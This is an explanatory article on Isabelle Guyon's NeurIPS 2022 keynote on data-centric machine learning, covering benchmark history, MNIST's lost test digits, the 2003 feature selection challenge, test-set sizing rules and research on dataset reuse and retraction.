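# Isabelle Guyon's NeurIPS 2022 keynote, "The Data-Centric Era: How ML is Becoming an Experimental Science"

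## The speaker, the conference and how machine learning tests its ideas

On 1 December 2022, the computer scientist Isabelle Guyon gave an invited talk, "The Data-Centric Era: How ML is Becoming an Experimental Science", at NeurIPS, an annual machine learning conference held that year in New Orleans. Machine learning (ML) is the building of programs that learn a task from examples. Joaquin Vanschoren, who had helped found the conference's track for papers about datasets, moderated. In the talk's official abstract, Guyon cited recent analyses for the view that ever bigger data and deeper networks are not a sustainable way to make progress. She added that the field increasingly relies on good data and good benchmarks, which are shared tests for comparing methods.

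### The occasion

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, or NIPS until 2018) was in its 36th year in 2022. According to NeurIPS's *2022 Fact Sheet* (2022), 15,530 people registered, 9,560 of them to attend in person, and researchers submitted 9,634 full papers. Reviewers decide which papers are accepted, but the organisers choose the invited speakers, and nobody referees their arguments. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2022 Keynote Speakers*, the programme chairs, Agarwal, Belgrave and colleagues (2022), wrote that invited talks had always led the community "to look beyond our own field", and that the chairs had picked pioneers from a variety of fields.

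NeurIPS listed seven invited talks that year. The philosopher David Chalmers asked whether a large language model could be conscious, and Alondra Nelson of the White House presented a blueprint for an AI bill of rights. Guyon spoke about how the researchers in the audience did their own work. Juho Kim, who studies how people interact with computers, had also addressed that subject in the same morning slot a day earlier. He proposed "interaction-centric AI" as a way past the limits of both model-centric and data-centric views.

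Guyon and about two dozen collaborators had gathered datasets and papers for the talk on a public preparatory website. There they called it the keynote of the Datasets and Benchmarks track, the part of NeurIPS that reviews papers about datasets and evaluation. The official programme does not list it under any track. The track label probably reflects the talk's subject rather than its standing, since Guyon spoke in the same hall as the other invited speakers. Vanschoren, the moderator, also supplied some of the material, as the collaborator responsible for the track's own papers and for benchmark platforms.

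### Guyon's work before the talk

Guyon earned a doctorate in physical sciences in Paris and then spent seven years at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T. There she worked with Bernhard Boser and Vladimir Vapnik on the support vector machine, a method for sorting things into two classes. Each example is a point x with a label y of +1 or −1. The method finds the boundary, w·x + b = 0, that separates the two groups with the widest possible empty strip between them. The strip is 2/‖w‖ wide, so in the simplest case training minimizes ‖w‖ while keeping y(w·x + b) at 1 or more for every example. Only the points on the edges of the strip, called support vectors, determine the boundary.

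Accounts differ slightly on who did what. BBVA, the Spanish bank whose foundation gave Guyon, Vapnik and Bernhard Schölkopf a prize in 2020, names Vapnik and Guyon as the creators. In her acceptance speech, Guyon (2021) credited her husband, Boser, with implementing the first version.

The support vector machine came with a mathematical argument for why a wide strip should work well on new data. Much of Guyon's later work instead used tests to find out how well methods do on new data. A biography on the website of the *Challenges in Machine Learning* workshop dates her first challenges to 2003. A challenge is a contest in which teams submit solutions to one task and the organisers rank them, usually on data the teams cannot see. According to the BBVA Foundation, she founded ChaLearn, a non-profit that runs challenges, in 2011. She also became community lead of CodaLab, an open-source platform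 where anyone can host a challenge.

In 2017, as general chair of the conference, Guyon launched its competition track. NIPS's *Competition track* (2017) lists data quality among the selection criteria and records 23 proposals, of which five were accepted. The track's chairs, Escalera and Weimer, thanked Guyon in *The NIPS ’17 Competition* (2018) for bringing them the idea. She made part of her 2022 argument in her foreword to that book, where she wrote that "the results are only as good as the data" and that real progress needs recurring contests with fresh and better data each year.

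The Datasets and Benchmarks track followed in 2021. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track*, Vanschoren and Yeung (2021) proposed it because researchers had too little incentive to publish work on datasets and benchmarks at NeurIPS. They thanked Guyon for comments on the announcement, but Agarwal and colleagues gave her a larger role, writing that she "pushed the creation" of the track as a member of the NeurIPS board.

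So Guyon was describing a change that she had helped bring about, with a co-founder of the track as moderator. This matters because her abstract dates the start of the "data-centric era" partly from the track's launch. The launch shows that some well-placed people wanted more work on data, but it is weaker evidence that the field at large was moving that way. The early submission numbers are also inconclusive. They fell slightly, from 484 papers in 2021 to 447 in 2022, the year Guyon's abstract described the new era as gaining momentum.

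When she gave the talk, Guyon had recently joined Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, as a research scientist. She was also professor of artificial intelligence at Université Paris-Saclay and president of ChaLearn. As of 2026, she is a director at Google DeepMind, which Google formed in 2023 by merging Brain with DeepMind, and she still holds her chair at Paris-Saclay.

### Training, testing and ranking

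In an invented example, a mushroom club has 1,000 photographs, each labeled edible or poisonous by an expert, and wants a program to label new ones. The club picks 800 photographs at random as the training set and keeps the other 200 as the test set. During training, the program repeatedly guesses a label for each of the 800, compares the guess with the expert's label, and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error. The club then stops adjusting the program, now called a model, and runs it on the 200 test photographs, which were not used in training. Model A labels 180 correctly, or 90%, and ranks ahead of Model B, which labels 176 correctly, or 88%. If 140 of the 200 mushrooms are edible, a program that always answers "edible" scores 70%, so a model should score higher than that.

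Once the club publishes the task, the photographs and the scoring rule for others to use, it has made a benchmark. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the division into training and test data the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes an "iron rule" under which researchers justify a new method largely by beating the best previous score on a relevant benchmark.

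The score can be misleading. Suppose Model C memorises the 800 training photographs, including the marks left by scratches on the lens. It scores 100% on those photographs but 72% on the test set. C has overfitted, meaning that it has fitted the peculiarities of one set of data and its results do not hold on new data. The test set makes this easy to detect.

A held-out test set gives less protection when people use it repeatedly. If a team builds twenty variants of a model, each with a true accuracy of 88%, it might report only the best test score. With 200 test photographs, chance gives each variant's score a standard deviation of about 2.3 percentage points. If the variants make errors independently, the best of the twenty scores will be about 92% on average. Real variants make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the effect.

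The best-known check on how much this happens in practice is *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, which covers more than a hundred contests on Kaggle, a commercial challenge platform. Contestants saw a running public ranking based on one set of held-back data, while a separate test set, used only once, decided the final order. If they had been tuning their models to the public data, the two rankings should have diverged. The comparison found little evidence of substantial overfitting, which mildly surprised the researchers. However, a public benchmark whose answers anyone can download lacks the protection of Kaggle's second test set, which the organisers keep from contestants.

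Data leakage is harder to catch. If the club's expert photographed every poisonous specimen on a grey laboratory tray and every edible one in the grass, a model could score close to 100% by recognising the tray. The club might also take five pictures of each mushroom and shuffle them all together, so that the same mushroom appears in both the training set and the test set. In either case, information about the answer has reached the model through its inputs or through the way the club split the data. Comparing training and test scores will not reveal the fault, because both are high, so the club has to test the model on photographs from somewhere else.

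*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) collects 20 reviews from 17 fields, each documenting errors in its field's use of machine learning. The errors affected 329 papers, and all 20 reviews reported leakage. The total is a lower bound because it includes only fields where someone had already looked for errors.

### Data-centric AI

Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who had co-founded Google Brain, campaigned for data-centric AI in 2021 and 2022. At a conference in early 2022, he defined it as "the discipline of systematically engineering the data used to build an AI system", as AIhub's *#AAAI2022 invited talks* (2022) reports. Ng described an AI system as code and data. Researchers commonly download a dataset and work on the code, but he proposed holding the code fixed and working on the data. A mushroom club that wanted a better score would usually try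 another model on the same photographs. Under Ng's approach, it would keep the model and correct the expert's mistakes, photograph edible specimens on the tray too, and add more photographs of the species that the model confuses.

Ng and two colleagues had turned the idea into a contest in 2021. They supplied a fixed model and asked entrants for training data, which consisted of images of handwritten Roman numerals. Some 489 teams entered. The organisers trained the model on each team's data and compared the scores, so that any differences came from the data and not from differences in the model. Ng acknowledged that a number of practitioners already worked this way. He wanted to pool their ideas and make the approach much easier for everyone else.

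Guyon's title joins this programme to a second claim, that machine learning is becoming an experimental science. The two are separable, because a company can clean its data for years without testing a hypothesis, and a researcher can run a careful experiment on a dataset that hasn't changed in decades.

### What makes a field experimental

Langley (1988) had used the phrase in the keynote's title 34 years earlier, in *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science*, an editorial in the journal *Machine Learning*. Langley argued that most learning algorithms were too complex for formal analysis, so researchers would have to experiment. Dietterich (1997), in *Fundamental Experimental Research in Machine Learning*, made the stronger argument that an algorithm's performance depends on how well its assumptions match the structure of the world, which mathematics cannot establish. A mathematician can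 stop at a proof, and an engineer can usually stop once the system works well enough for its purpose. An experimenter wants to know why it works and when it will stop working, which takes at least a hypothesis, controlled variation, measured uncertainty and replication.

In the mushroom example, the club suspects that Model A relies mainly on cap colour. Before testing this, the club should write down a hypothesis specific enough to be proved wrong, such as that accuracy will drop by at least ten points without colour. *The Scientific Method in the Science of Machine Learning* (2019) describes prior hypotheses and statistical testing as "extremely rarely explicitly found" in machine learning papers, and recommends a workshop that would accept papers based on their hypothesis and method, before anyone knows the result.

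To test the hunch, the club trains the same model twice with the same settings, once on the colour photographs and once on grey copies, so that only the colour differs. Langley defined an experiment as systematically varying one or more conditions and examining the effect, so a single training run does not count as one. A textbook chapter that Guyon later co-wrote makes the same distinction for data (Egele, Jacques Junior and colleagues, 2024, in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*). It contrasts a naturalist, who observes by leaving a camera in a forest, with a pet food company, which experiments by assigning different diets to dogs and measuring their energy. Langley thought machine learning was lucky because its researchers control so much, which makes it closer to physics than to astronomy.

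They do not always use that control. In *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science (Revisited)* (2006), Drummond returned to the editorial and concluded that the field had ignored most of its advice. Researchers typically tuned their own algorithm carefully and left the rival on its default settings, so the comparison varied both the algorithm and the effort spent tuning it.

Langley's advice on uncertainty has aged worst. He held that a researcher who controls the algorithm and generates the data artificially rarely needs repeated runs or statistical tests. But the mushroom photographs are a sample, and many modern models start training from random numbers, so two runs of the same program can score differently. Model A got four more photographs right than model B. Suppose they disagreed on 20 of the 200, with A right on 12 and B on 8. A fair coin tossed 20 times lands heads at least 12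 times in about a quarter of attempts, so A's lead could easily be luck. Drummond recommended reporting confidence intervals, which show how large a difference might be. He distrusted the usual significance tests because, with enough data, even a trivial difference will count as significant.

Replication means that somebody else gets the same result. Rerunning the club's code on the club's photographs would catch an arithmetic mistake but not the problem with the grey tray. A second club, using its own mushrooms and camera, would discover that problem at once.

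Benchmarks and challenges meet this standard in part. They score everyone the same way, and a well-run challenge protects its test data better than most papers do. But entrants usually change the model, the training procedure and the handling of the data all at once, so the ranking doesn't show which change made an entry win. Ng's contest controlled more than most because every team had the same model. Even so, a team that relabelled half the images and drew a thousand new ones could not have told from its score which of the two had helped.

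## Shared datasets and contests from the 1980s to 2021

In her abstract, Guyon promised to retrace how researchers had shared datasets and benchmarks since the 1980s. Two records suggest which milestones she had in mind. On the preparatory site, her collaborators wrote entries for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. An attendee's rough notes, *NeurIPS 2022*, list OpenML, Hugging Face and Kaggle, which host shared datasets, and Big-Bench, a set of tests for language models. The attendee did not name the speaker, but the entries match Guyon's subject. The notes omit the UCI repository and Guyon's 2003 contest, so both are background here.

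### The first shared collections

In 1987 David Aha and other graduate students at the University of California, Irvine (UCI), set up a public archive of machine learning datasets. Many were small, including one of the best known, which gives four measurements for each of 150 irises from three species. The archive let laboratories test their methods on the same data, but they could still split the data differently into training and test sets and choose which datasets to report. Guyon (2003) observed in *Design of experiments for the NIPS 2003 variable selection benchmark* that most published results on choosing input variables came from different datasets or different splits, which made them hard to compare.

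Handwriting researchers needed their own datasets. At Bell Labs in 1988, Guyon and Wayne Hubbard collected 1,200 digits from 12 writers. A survey by Guyon and several co-authors (1997) covered much larger datasets from universities and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

### MNIST and its lost digits

NIST's collection was already split into training and test digits. About 2,000 Census Bureau employees wrote the training digits, and 500 high-school students, whose writing was much harder to read, wrote the test digits. It was therefore impossible to tell from a low test score alone whether a program had learned poorly or had never seen high-school students' handwriting.

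In 1994, Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges mixed the two groups' digits to make MNIST, or "modified NIST", because they wanted results that did not depend on which samples were in which set. They explained this in a description reproduced in Idiap's *The MNIST Database of Handwritten Digits* (2014). They put the digits of 250 students in a new training set and those of the other 250 in a new test set, then added census employees' digits until each set had 60,000. They also kept each writer's digits in a single set, which prevents the leak that the mushroom club risked by photographing each specimen five times. Guyon co-wrote the first paper to mention MNIST, *Comparison of classifier methods* (Bottou, Cortes and colleagues, 1994).

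The makers released only 10,000 of the 60,000 test digits, possibly because the full set was slow to process on the computers of the time. The other 50,000 were lost. Over the next 25 years, hundreds of papers reported scores on the same 10,000 digits, and many researchers suspected that the field had overfitted to them.

In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) set out to recover the missing digits, which could settle the matter because nobody had tuned a model to them. They began with a two-paragraph account of how the makers had processed NIST's images. Following it gave them a training set with one zero too many and one eight too few. They then paired their training images with the official ones, inspected the worst matches, corrected their program and tried again, using only training images throughout. The extra zero turned out to be a duplicate that the makers had noticed and removed.

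They then trained a range of models on the official training set and scored each on both groups of test digits. The last four rows are for convolutional networks, a type of neural network designed for images.

| Model | Error on the official 10,000 | Error on the recovered 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
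| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Three networks combined | 0.24% | 0.32% |

Every model did slightly worse on the recovered digits, but the ranking hardly changed. Only ResNet-18 and VGG-11 swapped places, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Yadav and Bottou took the higher error rates as a sign that repeated use had made the public test set slightly less reliable, but far less so than people had feared.

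Overuse may not be the whole explanation. All the models were tested on the same 10,000 digits, so if those digits happen to be slightly easier than average, every model will score better on them. The nearest-neighbour method, which labels a digit by finding the most similar training digits, has almost nothing to tune, yet its error rate rose about as much as LeNet-5's.

Yadav and Bottou attributed the stable ranking to pairing, which means testing the models on the same digits. In their example, model A misreads 200 of the 10,000 digits and model B misreads 170. The error bars on the two scores overlap, but the models share most of their mistakes. A alone misreads 40 digits and B alone misreads 10, and only those 50 digits help determine which model is better. At 95% confidence, the difference between the two counts has to be at least 1.7 times the square root of their sum, or about 12,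 and here it is 30. The conclusion would hold even if this were one of 4,545 such comparisons. By contrast, after only 50 experiments, the error bar on A's 2% error rate would have grown to half a percentage point either way.

They concluded that a change in the kind of data is far more dangerous than an overused test set. MNIST cannot reveal that danger because its makers deliberately gave the training and test sets the same mixture of writers. Belay, Sun and Zhang wrote on the preparatory site that MNIST's limitations include its small group of writers and lack of variation.

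### ImageNet

Jia Deng, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues published ImageNet in 2009. Escalera and Jacques Junior write in *Popular Computer Vision Datasets and Benchmarks*, on the preparatory site, that it contains 14,197,122 images arranged by the categories of WordNet, a database of English word meanings. An annual contest from 2010 to 2017 used 1,000 of the categories, with about 1.28 million training images and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers withheld.

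Escalante and Kruchinina write in *Academic Competitions* that earlier object recognition contests had used thousands of images and dozens of categories. Entrants to the ImageNet contest struggled with its larger scale for two years. In 2012 AlexNet, a convolutional network, cut the error rate drastically, and such networks soon dominated the field. Convolutional networks were already reading digits in the 1990s. Escalante and Kruchinina call the contest a catalyst and a test bed for the change, without claiming that it produced the new methods.

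### A contest with planted noise

Escalante and Kruchinina also count Guyon's NIPS 2003 feature selection challenge among the oldest machine learning contests to withhold test data. A feature is a measurement that describes an example, such as the width of a mushroom's cap. Feature selection keeps the features that help predict the label and drops the rest.

Guyon held a contest because datasets had multiplied. In *Result Analysis of the NIPS 2003 Feature Selection Challenge*, Guyon, Gunn and colleagues wrote that researchers could hardly compare papers because there were so many datasets and so many ways to design an experiment. They cited "Data set selection", a 2002 spoof paper about choosing data that makes one's own algorithm look good. The attendee's notes on the 2022 keynote include the entry "Dataset selection Neurips2002", so Guyon probably mentioned the spoof in that talk too.

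The organisers prepared five two-class datasets and added useless features, which they called probes, to each. Guyon recorded the details in her design memo. The last three columns concern the size of the test set, and p is the error rate she expected from trial runs.

| Dataset | Task | Features | Probes among them | Expected error p | 100/p | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcene | Cancer or no cancer, from mass spectra | 10,000 | 3,000 | 15% | 667 | 700 |
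| Gisette | Handwritten 4 or 9, from MNIST | 5,000 | 2,500 | 3.5% | 2,857 | 6,500 |
| Dexter | News stories on corporate takeovers | 20,000 | 10,053 | 5.8% | 1,724 | 2,000 |
| Dorothea | Compounds that bind to thrombin, a clotting protein | 100,000 | 50,000 | 21% | 476 | 800 |
| Madelon | Artificial data | 500 | 480 | 10% | 1,000 | 1,800 |

A probe has to look like a real feature. For three of the datasets, Guyon made probes by taking columns of real values and shuffling each column among the examples. If the mushroom club shuffled its column of cap widths, the column would contain the same numbers, but each would belong to a random mushroom and could not help tell whether that mushroom was edible. For Dexter, whose features are word frequencies, Guyon generated imaginary words that were rare or common in realistic proportions. Madelon was difficult for a different reason. None of its 20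 informative features is useful by itself, so a method that examines features one at a time will miss them.

At the start, entrants received all the data except the labels for the validation and test sets, and the organisers concealed where the data came from. For 12 weeks, entrants could submit predictions for the validation set, the smaller of the two, and see their scores at once. The test set determined the final ranking. Entrants had to submit results for all five tasks, so they couldn't report only their best ones. The organisers compared entries in pairs on the same test examples, much as Yadav and Bottou later did. If two entries were too close to separate, the organisers favoured the one that used fewer features, then the one that had selected a smaller share of probes.

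Seventy-eight groups made 1,863 entries during the practice period, and 20 groups qualified for the first final ranking. Radford Neal and Jianguo Zhang won, with an average error of 6.84%. Their entry used 80% of the features, and 48% of those were probes. Neal also submitted an entry that used under 5% of the features, only 3% of them probes, and had an error of 8.20%. Guyon and colleagues concluded that methods could select features effectively, but that removing meaningless ones was not critical for accuracy.

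They could say this only because they had added the noise themselves. In ordinary medical data, nobody knows which of 10,000 measurements matter, so nobody can count how many irrelevant ones a method keeps. A probe, like the placebo in a drug trial, resembles the real thing but cannot have its effect, so every probe that a method selects is a known mistake.

The control had limits. Each dataset came in only one version, with its probes included, so the contest did not measure how much the noise reduced accuracy. The method of adding noise could also favour some entrants' methods. For Dorothea, Guyon ranked the features by a formula and shuffled the bottom half, which she acknowledged favoured anyone who used that formula. The organisers also controlled only the data. Several groups used the same type of model and got significantly different results. Guyon and colleagues thought this might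 come from how each group had chosen its settings, but the ranking could not confirm it, and they began planning another contest to study the question.

### How large a test set should be

Guyon chose the test set sizes with a rule that she still taught after the keynote. In the tutorial slides *Competitions and Benchmarks*, she asks how many examples are needed to report a score to a given number of significant digits.

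Let μ be the average loss that the organisers expect from the best entrants, and σ the standard deviation of the loss from one example to the next. With n independent examples, the standard error of the average is σ/√n, so an error bar of k standard errors extends kσ/√n either way. A score has v significant digits if the bar is no more than μ/10^v. An error rate of 10% ± 1%, for instance, has one. Setting kσ/√n equal to μ/10^v and solving for n gives

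n = k² · 10^(2v) · σ²/μ²

In classification, the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The average μ is the error rate p, and σ² is p(1 − p), which is close to p when p is small, so σ²/μ² is roughly 1/p. With one standard error and one significant digit (k = v = 1), the formula reduces to np = 100, so the test set should be large enough for the winner to make about 100 mistakes.

Model A in the mushroom club mislabelled 20 of 200 photographs, and at that 10% error rate the club needs about 1,000. The rule requires 10,000 examples at 1% error, which is the size of MNIST's test set, and 50,000 at 0.2%. The best model in Yadav and Bottou's comparison made only about 24 mistakes on the official digits, so MNIST's public test set had become too small for the models being tested. These sizes come from the least strict form of the rule, which uses one standard error, or 68% confidence. Reaching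 95% confidence takes about four times as many examples.

The rule goes back to *What size test set gives good error rate estimates?* (1998), which Guyon wrote with Vapnik and two speech recognition researchers, including Makhoul. They showed that 10,000 independent characters are enough when the error rate is around 1%. With 95% confidence, the true error rate is then at most 1.25 times the measured one, and a difference between two programs' error rates is significant if it is at least 0.3 times the measured rate. A thousand digits from one person don't count as a thousand independent characters. They suggested collecting 100 characters from each of 100 writers. MNIST's test digits come from nearly 300 writers.

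The rule depends on a guess about how well the winner will do. For Dorothea, a trial run had 21% error, so the rule gave 476 test examples, and Guyon kept 800 to be safe. The best entrants then got the error down to about 11%, and she concluded that 900 to 1,000 would have been better. The rule sets the error bar on a single score, but contest organisers usually want a stable ranking. Paired comparisons can often separate two models with far fewer examples, but no test set of reasonable size will separate two entrants who are practically equal. Guyon also recommended a trial run to check that the ranking is stable.

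### Platforms

The 2003 organisers built their own website to collect and score entries. Later organisers could use Kaggle, which opened in 2009, or CodaLab, which Microsoft released in 2013. According to Guyon's tutorial, CodaLab later moved to Université Paris-Saclay and grew to 50,000 users and 1,000 competitions.

CodaLab also let entrants submit a program instead of a list of predictions. In 2003 the organisers had to hand out the test examples without their labels, and two groups, including the winners, used those examples to improve their models, which the rules allowed. When entrants submit code, the organisers can run it on examples that no entrant has seen.

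OpenML, which Vanschoren founded, addresses the problem that UCI's archive had left open. A researcher's program downloads a task, which specifies the dataset and how to split it, then runs a model and publishes the result. Vanschoren (2022) showed that this takes only a few lines of code. OpenML also groups datasets into suites according to fixed criteria, which leaves researchers less room to choose datasets that make a model look good. In a later talk, *Benchmarking (in) AI research*, Vanschoren reported that one suite has 72 datasets and 3.8 million results.

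### A conference track for data

Archives and platforms did not supply the incentive that Vanschoren and Yeung found lacking when they proposed the track. *DMLR* (2023), a paper on data-centric research, uses MNIST to illustrate the problem. In October 2023, the papers describing NIST's original data had fewer than 150 citations, while the 1998 paper that people cite for MNIST had 60,000. The comparison is a little unfair because the 1998 paper also introduced LeNet-5, but LeCun and his co-authors did not cite NIST's papers in it.

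NeurIPS published very little of this work. Among 1,903 accepted papers, Vanschoren counted 4 that introduced new datasets and 10 that introduced benchmarks. His slide gives the year as 2021, but the count probably describes the December 2020 conference, the last before the new track opened. That conference accepted about 1,900 papers, while the 2021 conference accepted more than 2,300.

Part of the cause was the review process, which NeurIPS had designed for papers about algorithms. Thomas, Ghadiyaram and Vanschoren explained in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Datasets & Benchmarks Track* (2022) that reviewers often cannot judge a dataset without learning who made it, but the conference normally hides authors' names. Vanschoren said that most good dataset papers had been rejected for this reason alone, though he gave no figures. Most reviewers also did not know how to assess a dataset.

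*DMLR* credits the idea of a separate track to Vanschoren, Serena Yeung and Maria Xenochristou. The track let reviewers see authors' names where necessary. In return, authors had to explain how they had collected the data, what it contained, how people should use it and how they would keep it available. Vanschoren later reported that quite a few of the datasets had nevertheless become inaccessible.

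The track accepted 174 of its 484 submissions in 2021, compared with the 14 dataset and benchmark papers in Vanschoren's count. The figures are not quite comparable, because the track also accepted software and studies of how researchers use data, including a study of dataset reuse that appears in the attendee's notes. Some researchers had probably also been publishing such work elsewhere. A new track could hardly have attracted so many papers in its first year unless many researchers were already doing this work.

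## What the talk argued in December 2022

Neither Guyon's slides nor a transcript of the recording was available, so any account of her argument relies on three weaker sources. The official abstract is the most important source, although it describes only what Guyon planned to say. The preparatory site shows what she and her collaborators had gathered. An attendee's rough notes, *NeurIPS 2022*, are the only record of the talk itself, though their heading for it is just "Keynote -2".

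### From better methods to better data

Guyon began the abstract with the history of NeurIPS, giving each decade a dominant trend. In the pioneering years, the trend was neural networks trained by back-propagation, a procedure that calculates how much each of a network's internal numbers contributed to an error. More mathematical approaches followed, including kernel methods such as the support vector machine. Deep networks and big data came next.

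The data-centric era breaks this pattern, because a researcher can improve a dataset and still train a deep network on it. Guyon argued that further progress would come from better data.

Her reason was that "recent analyses" had found ever bigger data and deeper networks unsustainable. She did not name the analyses in the abstract, and the attendee did not record them. She may have used "sustainable" to refer to the money and energy required, or to diminishing returns. If a model's error fell with the tenth root of the amount of data, for example, halving the error would take 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as much data. Whether that is unsustainable depends on what the data costs and what the improvement is worth.

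Datasets had grown. On the preparatory site, Escalera and Jacques Junior list MNIST's files, which total less than 12 megabytes. Their page ends with a preliminary note by Guyon on LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million images that takes up 10 terabytes, more than 800,000 times as much.

Guyon also argued that researchers need good data not only for training but also to evaluate new ideas soundly and to stress-test models for reliability, fairness and protection against attacks. The mushroom club could test reliability by photographing its specimens in the rain. A bank could test fairness by comparing how often its model wrongly refuses loans to different groups. In a privacy attack, someone might try to work out from a hospital model's answers whether a particular patient's record was in the training set.

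These stress tests are the only part of the talk known to relate to AI safety. Guyon's abstract and the attendee's notes contain nothing about catastrophic risk or loss of control over AI, so the talk is not evidence of her views on either.

Last, Guyon argued that the new era was gaining momentum because data scientists spend more time on understanding problems, designing experimental settings and engineering datasets than on models. Her collaborator Romain Egele had made a similar point that April. The summary of his talk, *Data-centric AI* (Egele, 2022), said that practitioners spend most of their time preparing data, which researchers almost always take as given. Neither gave a figure. Time is also a poor measure of importance, since people may spend most of it on data simply because cleaning data is slow. But if Egele was right about this mismatch between practice and research, practitioners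 had good reason to want more research on data.

Only the phrase "experimental settings" connects the abstract to the title's claim that ML is becoming an experimental science. Guyon did not define an experimental science in the abstract or explain how relying on good data would make ML one.

### Biased but useful

Guyon promised to discuss controversial topics and pressing issues but did not list them in the abstract. The attendee's notes give some idea of them, with one entry on "Bias in the data generation" followed by "All datasets are biased, some are useful". The second entry adapts the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong but some are useful, and may be Guyon's wording or the attendee's paraphrase.

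A biased dataset differs systematically from what it is supposed to represent. Guyon had asked her collaborators to describe each dataset's purpose and potential flaws, and their entry on IMDB-Wiki shows that how much a flaw matters depends on the purpose. IMDB-Wiki contains 523,051 photographs of people, mostly actors, labelled with their ages. Its makers calculated each age from the person's date of birth and the photograph's date. But many of the photographs are film stills, and some films took years to produce, so an actor may look younger than the label. The dataset could still help train a program to estimate ages roughly, but it would be a poor test of whether the program is accurate to within a year.

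After a gap, the attendee's notes include an entry that begins "Some hot topics" and mentions a need for high-quality simulators. The abstract also uses the phrase "hot topics", but the surrounding entries concern treatments and cells, so the attendee may have been in another session by then.

The preparatory site is a better guide to the controversies. Vanschoren and Guyon drafted a selection of ten papers from the Datasets and Benchmarks track. Some present new data, such as on wildfires and self-driving cars, but four are critical studies of how researchers use data. Only one of the four, *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, also appears in the attendee's notes, so it is the only one Guyon probably mentioned on stage.

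### A few datasets that everyone uses

Bernard Koch, Emily Denton, Alex Hanna and Jacob Foster won a best paper award in 2021 for *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*. They used Papers with Code, an online catalogue, to trace which datasets tens of thousands of papers used as benchmarks. They grouped the papers into about 130 "task communities", each working on one problem. Koch explained the results in a 2022 AIhub interview, *The life of a dataset in machine learning research*.

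The team measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for unequal incomes. Suppose a community has n datasets, used by x₁, x₂, … xₙ papers, with an average of m papers each. The coefficient is

G = Σ|xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²m)

where the sum covers every ordered pair of datasets. If 100 papers use four datasets 25 times each, G is 0. If one dataset gets 70 papers and the others get 10 each, G is 360/800, or 0.45.

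Many communities concentrated on a few datasets, and concentration had been rising since 2015. Communities created datasets for their own tasks, but their papers more often used datasets borrowed from other tasks. Language research was a partial exception, as it created more of its own datasets and borrowed less. Roughly 400 institutions had created datasets, but about 12 of them supplied the datasets behind at least half of all use, mostly through one or two popular datasets each.

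Koch gave two explanations. The first is that good datasets can cost millions of dollars, and few institutions have the data to make one, such as enough recordings from self-driving cars. The second is that a researcher may know of a more suitable dataset but choose the famous one because reviewers will recognise it.

These findings support Guyon's emphasis on data, because a flaw in a dataset does more damage when a whole community uses it. They do not show that the field had become more reliant on benchmarks, since the team measured how use was spread across datasets, not the total amount of use. They also qualify the "effervescence" Guyon saw in dataset sharing, because many researchers kept using old datasets even as new ones appeared.

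Koch stressed that the study measured a risk and did not establish harm. He called the risk overfitting, in a broader sense than the overfitting to a reused test set that Yadav and Bottou had looked for in MNIST. A model may do well on fresh examples from the same source but fail elsewhere because a community has worked for years on a narrow range of data. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (2022) also links fewer benchmarks to a community overfitting to its task.

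Widely used datasets are also hard to withdraw. In *Mitigating dataset harms requires stewardship* (2021), Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cite three datasets of people's pictures: Labeled Faces in the Wild, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC. The makers of the last two had retracted them after objections. The researchers found that a dataset can keep causing ethical problems through altered versions and models trained on it, and that unclear licences add to the difficulty.

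*Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) describes a dataset that was taken down on 2 June 2019 after a *Financial Times* investigation. Peng had already found that people could still download the dataset and its derivatives, and that researchers were still publishing papers based on them. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* reports that hundreds of papers relied on such retracted datasets.

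One proposed remedy is stewardship, in which an organisation, possibly independent, would oversee a dataset's use for as long as it exists. According to the ethics report, this is unlikely to attract funding or earn academics much credit while their field rewards record scores. The study supports Guyon's view that data needs sustained attention, but it also shows a problem for an experimental science. Once a dataset's makers withdraw it, nobody can properly repeat the experiments that used it, but if copies keep circulating for that purpose, the people in the pictures remain exposed.

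### What a score can hide

Even a suitable dataset can give a misleading score. *Are We Learning Yet* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 107 survey papers from fields including computer vision, recommender systems and computational biology. It found surprisingly consistent criticisms and sorted them into types of failure, which Contentsquare's company blog post *NeurIPS 2021* summarises. The first four types in the table concern internal validity (whether the score is sound for the task itself), and the last concerns external validity (whether progress carries over to other tasks). The mushroom examples are invented.

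| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Differences in implementation | Two members program the same method and score 90% and 86% |
| Errors in the test set | The expert mislabels some of the test photographs |
| Overfitting through reuse | The club keeps whichever of its twenty variants did best on the test set |
| Weak baselines | The club tunes its own model for a week and leaves the rival on default settings |
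| Poor transfer | The better model for mushrooms is the worse one for berries |

Liao and colleagues also took a random sample of 140 papers from four large conferences between 2016 and 2021. After excluding 37 that did not fit the benchmark format, they found that the rest tested their methods on 4.1 datasets on average. More than 65% used three or fewer, which is a small basis for claiming that a method is better in general. Their review of surveys is weaker evidence of how often evaluations fail, because the number of complaints in surveys does not show what share of papers are at fault.

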